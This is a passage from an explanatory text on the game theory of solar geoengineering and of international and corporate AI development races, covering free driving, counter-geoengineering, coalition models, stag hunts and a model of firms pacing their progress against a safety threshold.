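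Weitzman proposed a vote in which raising the level of geoengineering would need three quarters of the votes and lowering it only one quarter. He proved that this rule gives the best level if overshooting hurts everyone three times as much as undershooting by the same amount, and if deployment is free. In the example above, with equal votes, A could use this rule to hold cooling at 0.2°C. Overshooting and undershooting hurt equally in that example, so a simple majority would do better, setting cooling at B's 0.6°C.

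Weitzman himself called the scheme naive, because there are very few precedents for binding international votes. C could also ignore the result, so the vote does not solve the commitment problem.

### Coalitions that keep others out

Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, doubt that a small state acting alone could keep cooling the planet if this harmed much of the world, because the harmed powers would intervene. In their model, only a sufficiently powerful coalition can deploy solar geoengineering, and its members can refuse entry to others. They find that members want the coalition to be as small as possible while still being powerful enough to deploy it.

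To see why, suppose any two of the three states are strong enough, members settle on the average of what they want, and B now wants 0.9°C. B and C would choose 0.95°C, close to what each prefers. Letting A in would pull the average down to 0.7°C, so both vote to keep A out.

This is the opposite of the problem with emission treaties, where members want more countries to join and outsiders prefer to stay out. But much depends on the membership rule. In 2020 work by Wilfried Rickels and colleagues, any country may join, and nearly all have reason to because members get a say over the temperature.

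### Cooling against warming

Weitzman assumed that other states could not undo the free driver's work. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, dropped that assumption. Counter-geoengineering would either neutralise the particles or add a strong warming gas. In a version with two states, state i's payoff is

**πᵢ = −(b/2)(aᵢ − G)² − (c/2)gᵢ²,**

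where aᵢ is the cooling it wants, gᵢ is the cooling it produces (negative if it warms the planet), G is the total, b measures the harm from a wrong temperature and c the cost of intervening.

Suppose A wants 1.4°C of cooling and B wants 0.6°C, with b = 10 and c = 1. Acting alone, A cools the planet by 1.3°C. If B can warm the planet, its best reply is to undo about 0.6°C of that cooling, which is most of the excess over what it wants. A then raises its cooling to 1.8°C, B responds again, and the escalation ends only when further intervention becomes too expensive for both.

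| Outcome | A's action | B's action | Total cooling | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving | Cools 1.3°C | None | 1.3°C | −0.89 | −2.26 |
| Climate clash | Cools 4.5°C | Warms 3.5°C | 1.0°C | −11.02 | −6.83 |
| Moratorium | None | None | 0 | −9.80 | −1.80 |
| Joint deployment | Cools 0.5°C | Cools 0.5°C | 1.0°C | −1.02 | −0.82 |

The clash produces about the same temperature as joint deployment, but at enormous expense. It is also fragile, since a failure on either side would change the temperature by several degrees.

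The prospect of a clash can make A cooperate. Without counter-geoengineering, A prefers free driving to joint deployment and refuses a treaty. When B can use counter-geoengineering, A's payoff without a treaty is −11.02, so A accepts joint deployment.

The threat can also backfire. If A wants 1.6°C of cooling and B wants 0.4°C, B prefers a moratorium to joint deployment. Heyen and colleagues assume that a moratorium wins when the states disagree about which treaty to sign. The combined payoff is then −13.6, compared with −6.7 under free driving. If the two states want nearly the same amount of cooling, say 1.08°C and 0.92°C, B rejects joint deployment because A will pay for most of the cooling anyway, and a mild clash follows.

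Finus and Furini (2022) called this line of work "a mix of science fiction and war games". Nobody has built a counter-geoengineering system, and the model ignores side effects, but its basic mechanism can be tested in experiments with people.

### The laboratory test

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020) put 144 students in Bologna into teams of two. The payoffs were the same as in the three-state example, and each team started every round with 150. Teams wanted a total of 2, 6 or 10 units, depending on their type, and nobody mentioned the climate. The teams played ten rounds in pairs, then 15 rounds in groups of six, with two teams of each type. Half the groups could only add units, while the others could also remove them.

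| Groups of six teams | Could only add | Could also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Average total (best: 6) | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Predicted earnings, as a share of the best possible | 87% | 67% |
| Actual earnings, as a share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Average earnings of teams wanting 2 | 70 | 33 |
| Average earnings of teams wanting 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Average earnings of teams wanting 10 | 115 | 23 |

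The first column strongly supports free driving. The total was almost exactly the predicted amount, and the teams that wanted 10 units supplied 86% of it.

In the second column the average total was nearly perfect, but earnings collapsed. Groups hit 6 units in only 4.4% of rounds. The total was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. These swings destroyed 44% of the possible earnings, twice as much as teams wasted by working against each other. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that teams at the extremes held back to avoid an escalation, which made their choices hard for the other teams to predict. In pairs, where each team had only one opponent to predict, the swings destroyed just 8%.

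The experiment suggests that if states failed to reach an agreement, the clash would be worse than the theory predicts. It did not test whether fear of a clash would lead them to agree, because the teams could not talk to each other or sign a treaty.

### Does the option weaken emission cuts?

The most common objection to geoengineering is that governments will cut emissions less if they expect a cheap fix. In *Geoengineering*, Gernot Wagner calls this "mitigation deterrence" and considers the concern well founded. He cites Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who argued for easing off emissions cuts in 2008, while Congress was fighting over a climate bill.

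Millard-Ball argued that the option to geoengineer could instead strengthen emission cuts, because other countries may cut more to stop a desperate country from deploying it. His model ends the usual treaty game with a stage in which each country decides whether to geoengineer. A country that deploys gains g − Q, where Q is the world's total emission cut, and every other country loses d.

In the ten-country example from the previous section, b = c = 1. If g is 20, countries acting alone each cut 1 unit, so Q is 10 and deployment is tempting. A treaty requiring 2 units from each country raises Q to 20, which removes the temptation and gives each member a payoff of 18. A country that broke the treaty would cut only 0.9 units, and somebody would then deploy. Its expected payoff would be about 18.6 − 0.9d, so it stays in the treaty if d is at least 0.67. In that case, all ten countries can sustain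 cuts twice as deep as they would make alone.

If d is smaller, the treaty fails, somebody deploys, and each country acting alone cuts 0.9 units instead of 1. The same model thus produces either result, depending on the harm to bystanders. Deeper cuts need a more frightening threat, and for the jointly best cuts of 10 units each, g would have to be 100 and d at least 46.

The threat of deployment works much like Barrett's climate threshold, a comparison Millard-Ball also makes, so it has the same weakness. Countries would need to know roughly how much warming a desperate state would tolerate, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that cooperation collapses when a threshold is too uncertain. The game also has a bad equilibrium, in which everyone expects deployment and no single country can cut emissions enough to prevent it.

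Fabre and Wagner (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Geoengineering in climate negotiations*, using only each side's ranking of the outcomes. In their model, the world gets high emission cuts (H) only if both sides choose them and low cuts (L) otherwise, but either side can impose geoengineering (G).

| | Less vulnerable side ranks L > H > G | Less vulnerable side ranks L > G > H |
|---|---|---|
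| **Vulnerable side ranks H > G > L** | High cuts | Geoengineering |
| **Vulnerable side ranks H > L > G** | Low cuts | Low cuts |

High emissions cuts are the outcome only when the vulnerable side is desperate enough to prefer geoengineering to low cuts and the other side fears geoengineering more than it dislikes the cost of high cuts. If either side ranks geoengineering first, geoengineering is the outcome.

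Both models depend on the threat being believable. Millard-Ball's title refers to Tuvalu, an island state that rising seas could make uninhabitable and that might accept almost any side effects of geoengineering. But if Ricke and colleagues are right, stronger states would stop Tuvalu from acting. Millard-Ball concedes that they might use force, though he thinks public sympathy for such a country would make this less likely.

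Timing is a bigger problem because both models assume that emission cuts can remove a state's wish to deploy geoengineering. But a state already in an emergency cannot wait decades for cuts to work. Heyen and colleagues left emission cuts out of their model for this reason. The threat of deployment therefore has to change behaviour well before any state is desperate enough to carry it out. Fabre and Wagner also rule out combining moderate geoengineering with high emission cuts, which some governments might like best.

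In *SRM on the table*, Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023) simulate 17 regions that can form coalitions to choose both emissions cuts and solar geoengineering. Only a coalition with more than half of world output could geoengineer. Of the 1,853 coalitions just large enough to qualify, one was stable without geoengineering and between 493 and 666 were stable with it, depending on the side effects. These counts assume that a coalition dissolves when a member leaves. If the remaining members stay together instead, no coalition is stable without geoengineering and 91 to 229 are stable with it.

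Geoengineering provided most of the cooling. It lowered the temperature in 2100 by 1 to 3.5°C, while the coalitions' emission cuts lowered it by about 0.5°C. Cuts by all regions acting together would have lowered it by almost 1.5°C. Here geoengineering holds a coalition together as a reward for members, which is closer to issue linkage than to Millard-Ball's threat. Emission cuts rise somewhat, but the world comes to depend on continued spraying.

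### Research and private ventures

Fabre and Wagner's argument implies that research could undermine large emissions cuts, because those cuts depend on uncertainty about the risks of geoengineering. If scientists showed that geoengineering was safe, the less vulnerable side would stop fearing it, and it would be used instead. If they showed that it was catastrophic, the vulnerable side would no longer threaten to use it, and cuts would be small.

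Research has expanded nonetheless. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to studying ways of cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments. But scientists quoted by the news site CleanTechnica (2026) call it "fundamentally naive" to expect small experiments to settle the important questions, because natural variation in clouds and currents would mask their effects. They estimate that the same programme of injections could produce anywhere from under 1°C to 3°C of cooling after ten years. If they are right, the uncertainty that Fabre and Wagner rely on will last for some time.

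That range also undermines the free-driver model, in which a state picks a temperature and gets it. A state that aimed for 1°C of cooling and got 3°C could regret acting even if nobody retaliated. The regional effects are no easier to control. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, warned in a report covered by CleanTechnica (2025) that careless deployment could worsen regional climate change.

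Private companies may increase the number of possible free drivers. Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop particles and equipment that it intends to offer to governments. A state without the necessary engineers could then buy the capability. Florida banned geoengineering the same year, but the ban cannot keep out particles that another country releases, because they spread around the world.

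## AI races as a single choice between racing and restraint

Like a free driver in solar geoengineering, a state that develops advanced AI carelessly may endanger every other state. It may also reach a valuable prize first, which tempts the others to be careless too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much later work on AI races starts from.

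### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team's capability lies between 0 and μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

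Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

**s = μ/(en),**

or at full safety if this is above 1. Safety falls as teams become more hostile or more numerous. It rises with μ, because cutting corners achieves less when abilities vary widely. With μ = 1.5, the chance of disaster is as follows.

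| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowledge does harm because some teams learn from it that they need to cut back on safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety until the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. At e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

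Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so a small lead improves a state's chances but doesn't settle the race. States cut safety sharply when they learn they are close together, but compete less when they learn they are far apart. Albert Einstein, for example, later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. Because knowledge of the states' positions can have either effect, making it public is more dangerous than keeping it private only if small leads are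 highly decisive.

Other models changed who bears the risk or how many firms compete. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the danger falls only on the developer that ignores safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

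Most of the dispute about states concerns a simpler choice between racing and holding back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Their model assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI.

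Let V be the extra value of coming first instead of second. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

If B holds back, accelerating gains A (0.5 − x)V and costs it c. If B accelerates, A pays c whatever it does, so it gains by accelerating too. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

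**(0.5 − x)V > c,**

and a stag hunt if c is larger. Suppose coming second is worth 2, coming first is worth 10, and x is 0.25, so that accelerating alone gains A 2 before the shared cost. At c = 1 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at c = 3 in a stag hunt. Even then, A needs to be at least (0.5 − x)V/c, or 67%, confident that B will hold back.

The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption and argues that it makes racing self-defeating. Rivals who shared the assumption would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower would also threaten the country that built it if its builders lost control. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their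 own country's democratic institutions. The paper concludes that states that put survival first are in a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. They lower the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because a decisive lead may be hard to get. They raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring further benefits.

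| A's payoff | Both restrain | A restrains alone | A races alone | Both race | Confidence A needs in B's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues' formula, c = 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | No level is enough |
| The same formula, c = 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 67% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, first version | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | No level is enough |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final version | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
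| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 11% |

(The last row follows Katzke and Futerman's text. Their printed table matches it only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

The two camps disagree about whether a state that races alone ends up better off than under mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first revision makes mutual racing worse, which doesn't settle this question and leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. Their second makes racing alone exactly as good as mutual restraint, and only the third produces a stag hunt. The third revision is the most open to challenge, since an advocate of racing could reply that it assumes extra benefits from cooperation that are themselves in doubt.

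*The AI Race is not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum essay, expresses the same point as a probability. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone loses control with probability q. It gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not. Its expected payoff is therefore (1−q)W − qD, which falls below 0 and makes the game a stag hunt once q exceeds W/(W+D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

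The damage from losing the race does not appear in that threshold, although many arguments for racing depend on it. It does affect how confident each side must be that the other will hold back before restraint is the better choice. If q is 15%, W is 1 and D is 9, each side needs to be 63% confident when the damage from losing is 1, and 77% confident when it is 3. Fear of losing therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual restraint much harder to reach.

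Katzke and Futerman probably underestimate how much trust cooperation requires. They say that verification could be far from perfect, and 11% confidence is indeed very little. But in one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It builds because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. On those figures, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and domestic upheaval, which would lower that threshold, but the gap between 11% and 90% shows how much the case for easy cooperation depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

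### A leader and a laggard

The models above mostly treat the two sides as equally strong. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a leader and a laggard that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far ahead the leader is, with 0 meaning parity.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
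- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C):** how bad it is for both states if the winner loses control. Each then gets −C.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the equations it acts as luck, making the stronger state less certain to win.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced loses control 15% of the time, while a winner that paused never does. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of similar magnitude.

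If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If one state races while the other pauses, the effect is the same as adding 0.15 to the racing state's capability. When the two states are equally capable and σ = 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let b = 0.15/σ. The state will answer a pause with a pause if

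**C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−b))L − 1,**

and will pause even against a racing rival if

**C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^b − 1)L − 1.**

L is larger for the laggard, so the laggard must fear disaster more than the leader does before it will pause. Comparing both conditions for both states gives four regions. In the harmony region, the only equilibrium is for both states to pause, and in the preemption region, it is for both to race. The trust region is a stag hunt, in which both of these outcomes are equilibria. In the subversion region, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table shows the values of C at which each region occurs.

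| Region | Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Parity, W = 0.7 | Parity, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 | Below 0.8 | Below 0.8 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | 0.8 to 5.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Subversion | None | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | None | None |
| Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 | Above 5.9 | Above 2.2 |

As two equal states come to fear an uncontrolled system more, the game between them changes from preemption to trust and then to harmony. Both changes happen at lower levels of fear if the prize for winning is smaller. More uncertainty (σ) has the same effect because it reduces the advantage of racing alone, which raises a state's chance of winning only to 68% at σ = 0.2.

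A lead has more complicated effects. With a gap of 0.2, the leader would still win 62% of the time if it paused while the laggard raced, so at moderate values of C it prefers to pause and keep its likely victory safe. The laggard accepts the risk and races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Preemption persists up to the highest value of C, about 3.1, when the gap is around 0.13. At that gap, the laggard is already reluctant to pause, but the leader does not yet feel secure enough to pause alone.

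*Safety Not Guaranteed* takes a milder view of the laggard. In its model, a laggard that is weak, or only a moderate rival of the leader, deploys a risky technology only after catching up.

Roussel and colleagues say their model differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues by allowing a disaster to do more harm than winning does good. But Armstrong's enmity parameter already covers this, because converting the same preferences to the earlier scale gives an enmity of W/(1 + C). For example, W = 1 and C = 9 give an enmity of 0.1. The regions of trust and subversion arise instead because each state must choose between full safety and a fixed gamble, whereas Armstrong's teams could adjust their safety by degrees.

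The modeled "pause" is also more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because two states that pause still develop superintelligence, without any risk, and the winner still collects its prize. A ban that delayed those benefits for decades would be harder to sustain than the table implies. The 15% figure sets both the risk and the speed a state gains by racing. If both were 5%, states at parity would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 to reach trust, but only 5.2 instead of 8.9 to reach harmony.

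Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters from AI researchers, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the new national AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence of concern, but none of them limited how fast anyone could develop AI, so they do not show that any government has crossed a threshold.

### Whether two dangers add up

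If B is already running a dangerous project, A's project may add a lot of danger or almost none. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows that this difference can decide which game the states are playing. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. In the model, a developer that starts this process gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both sides.

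If the damage adds up, two such projects do 2r of damage to each side. At the other extreme, they do only r, the same as one project, perhaps because such projects either always end in disaster or never do. These are A's payoffs, where restraint means not starting the process.

| | Both restrain | A restrains alone | A defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, r = 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
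| Damage adds up, r = 3/4 | 0 | −3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Damage adds up, r = 3/2 | 0 | −3/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Damage does not add up, r = 3/4 | 0 | −3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Damage does not add up, r = 3/2 | 0 | −3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

When damage adds up and r is 1/4, each side does best to go ahead, and both end up better off than if neither had. At 3/4, going ahead is still each side's best choice, but both would be better off if neither did, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 3/2, a project harms its own developer more than it helps, so each side holds back whatever the other does.

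When the damage from the two sides does not add together, the game at r = 3/4 is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides gain by going ahead. At r = 3/2 the game is a stag hunt. If B has already started, A can't make the world safer by holding back and would only give up the benefit.

Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is that flammable, a single candle will burn it down. Neither would light one if living there alone, yet both lighting them is an equilibrium. The tenants could reach that equilibrium out of habit, if they had always burned tiny candles and the shops now sold only huge ones. AI developers may likewise expect each other to continue because everyone did so when the systems were weaker.

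Conitzer suspects the truth lies between the two extremes. If a second project adds a fraction a of the first one's damage, the game is a stag hunt only when r is above 1 and ar is below 1. For example, if each project independently has a 15% chance of destroying everything, the second adds 85% as much danger as the first, so r must be between 1 and about 1.18. Above that range, each side holds back whatever the other does. The range is much wider if both projects would fail for the same reason, such as an unsolved problem in controlling AI.

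In Conitzer's game, each developer gets its benefit of 1 even if the other also develops. If the two instead competed for a single prize of 1 with even chances, and the damage were no greater when both developed, mutual development would be worth 1/2 − r to each. At r = 3/4 that is −1/4, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Abraham and colleagues assume both a single prize and a shared cost that does not grow when the second country accelerates. They acknowledge that a growing cost would change their results. In the example with c = 3, if the second country's acceleration added another 3 to the cost, each country would hold back even if its rival raced.

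### Testing the shared assumptions

**The model assumes two players who each act as one.** A state can hold back only if its AI companies do. In the example with c = 3, A needs to be 67% confident that B will hold back. If B has five leading companies and each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 59%. People also respond to more than expected payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a two-player experiment in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but a greater risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Players made more unsafe choices when they fell behind, which fits the reckless laggard in the subversion region.

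Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead in AI would let a state dominate the rest. Rivals might steal the leader's system, copy much of it by studying its answers, or sabotage the project. Very rapid progress could produce a larger lead, but would also make loss of control more likely. In Abraham and colleagues' model, halving V halves the gain from being the only state to race, which favours restraint. But a system too weak to defeat other states may also do less harm if it escapes, and if c halves as well, the game does not change. A smaller prize therefore strengthens the case for restraint only if the danger remains largely the same.

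**Agreed beliefs about danger.** Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same estimate of c. Experts disagree even about whether acceleration raises or lowers the danger. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. When estimates differ, one government with a low estimate is enough to start a race. Suppose A thinks c is 3, B thinks it is 1, and each knows what the other thinks. B will accelerate whatever A does. A knows this and accelerates too, although it believes both will get a payoff of 3 instead of 6.

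Sharing evidence about the danger could therefore help, even where sharing information about capabilities would make the race more reckless. But racing makes states less likely to share that evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would encourage secrecy, hinder public debate about the risks and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

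Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives, rather than only once, and benefit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose a round without AGI is worth 2 to each country if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 to a country that accelerates alone. With c = 1, a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. But if any acceleration ends restraint for good, both countries can keep holding back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one half.

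Repeating the game may not always help states cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, begins with a single round in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding shared dangers that accumulate over time.

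Abraham and colleagues assume the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round, but it would presumably rise as the technology improved. In the example, restraint would then fail once AGI became more likely than not to arrive in the next round. If both countries foresaw that point, each would have reason to accelerate before it.

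## AI races over time

In most of the games in the previous section, each state chooses only once, but real developers can change speed from month to month and respond to their rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported him, but each company may still fear that another will press ahead if it slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

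### Racing and pacing

In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability grows at its chosen speed, so racing for two years adds 2 units. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate λ of disaster, which may rise as the leader's capability moves further above the threshold. A disaster is a terminal catastrophe for both firms because it permanently ends their profits.

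Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate

**e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),**

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Each unit of its own capability raises its profits by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, two firms with equal capabilities race up to the safety threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is ahead, the other races to draw level, and the leader does whatever is best for itself in response.

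Suppose the discount rate r is 0.10 a year, α is 0.08, β is 0.03 and g is 0.5, and λ is the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits grow by 5% a year if both firms race and 2.5% if both pace. For firms that start level at the threshold, the two patterns have these values, in years of current profit:

- **Pacing:** 1/(r − g(α−β)) = 1/0.075 = 13.3
- **Racing:** 1/(r − (α−β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

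Pacing is worth more once λ exceeds 0.025. That compares two joint outcomes, though, and firms can get stuck in the worse one. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

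The cutoffs here are 0.025 and 0.04, so the value comparison gives the point where pacing becomes possible, but not the point where racing stops being an equilibrium.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 13.3 | 16.7 | Racing |
| 2% | 13.3 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 3% | 13.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10.0 | Pacing |

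The lower cutoff depends on what a firm can get by acting alone. If firm A races alone from a level start, its own systems set the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. A will therefore break any promise to pace if racing is worth more than pacing.

The upper cutoff comes from the case where B always races. If A starts level and slows down alone, B's systems still push the frontier up, so A loses profit and gains no safety. If A has a lead, slowing down reduces the danger until B catches up. Two years at half speed would leave A with one unit less capability, which costs it about 8% of its later profits, but would spare it two years of hazard. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if 2λ is more than 0.08. At a hazard of 3%, A keeps racing if B always races, although both would prefer to pace.

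When the hazard rises with distance, λ in these conditions stands for an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

In this model, stronger rivalry (a larger β) makes pacing easier to sustain. If β were 0.05 instead of 0.03, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.025 to 0.015, because each firm would gain less from a joint race. The upper cutoff would stay at 0.04, so racing would be an equilibrium at the same hazards, but pacing would also be an equilibrium over more of that range.

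Firms can also start too late for a pause to be worthwhile. If two evenly matched firms are already above the threshold and the hazard is 3%, they will pause to let safety catch up only if that takes less than about 1.2 years. At a hazard of 5%, they will wait up to about 4.6 years. If safety would take longer than these limits to catch up, they keep racing, because during a pause their existing systems remain dangerous and their profits stop growing.

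### The threat of a future race

As in the folk theorem, the Grim strategy can sustain the agreement here by punishing a breach with a permanent race. At a hazard of 3%, a firm that breaks the agreement gives up a future worth 13.3 for one worth 12.5. The threat is credible as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that always races.

Unlike a player who cheats in the earlier repeated games, this firm gains nothing before its rival punishes it, because the rival sees the breach and reacts at once.

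AI companies often use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a system and deploying it. The rival sees the system only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring profit and risk. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag gains a lead of (1−g)L before its rival can respond. At a hazard of 3%, the value of breaking the agreement rises from 12.5 with no lag towards 15.4 as the lag grows, and it exceeds the value of pacing once the lag reaches about 5.2 years.

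At 2.6%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about 11 months. From 4% upwards, pacing can be sustained with any lag, because a state would not benefit from racing even if its rival never noticed. These limits are long partly because everything in the example happens slowly. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, the 5.2-year limit would fall to about six months.

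Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms may gain by committing to such openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness can also make close rivals more reckless. In their model, a state uses the information to judge how hard it has to compete, whereas here a firm can use it to respond to a breach.

### Why faster safety work may not end the race

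Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. In the example with a constant hazard of 3%, racing stops being an equilibrium once g passes 0.625. But a constant hazard means a system barely above the threshold is as dangerous as one far above it. If risk instead starts at zero and grows with distance above the threshold, faster safety work also makes racing safer, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly.

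Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. Suppose the yearly hazard rises by 0.3 percentage points for each unit of capability above the threshold, and the other numbers stay the same. At g = 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. As g approaches 1, pacing becomes an equilibrium too, but racing remains one. Safety research can make an agreement possible, but the firms still have to reach it.

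The players are firms, and the paper's only claim about states is in a footnote, where Fudenberg and Koh say they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would presumably care about deaths as well as lost income, which would make pacing easier to sustain. But in the model, a lead raises a firm's profits without ever letting it eliminate its rival, and governments may fear that a lead in advanced AI would let one state eliminate another.

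### When waiting means losing

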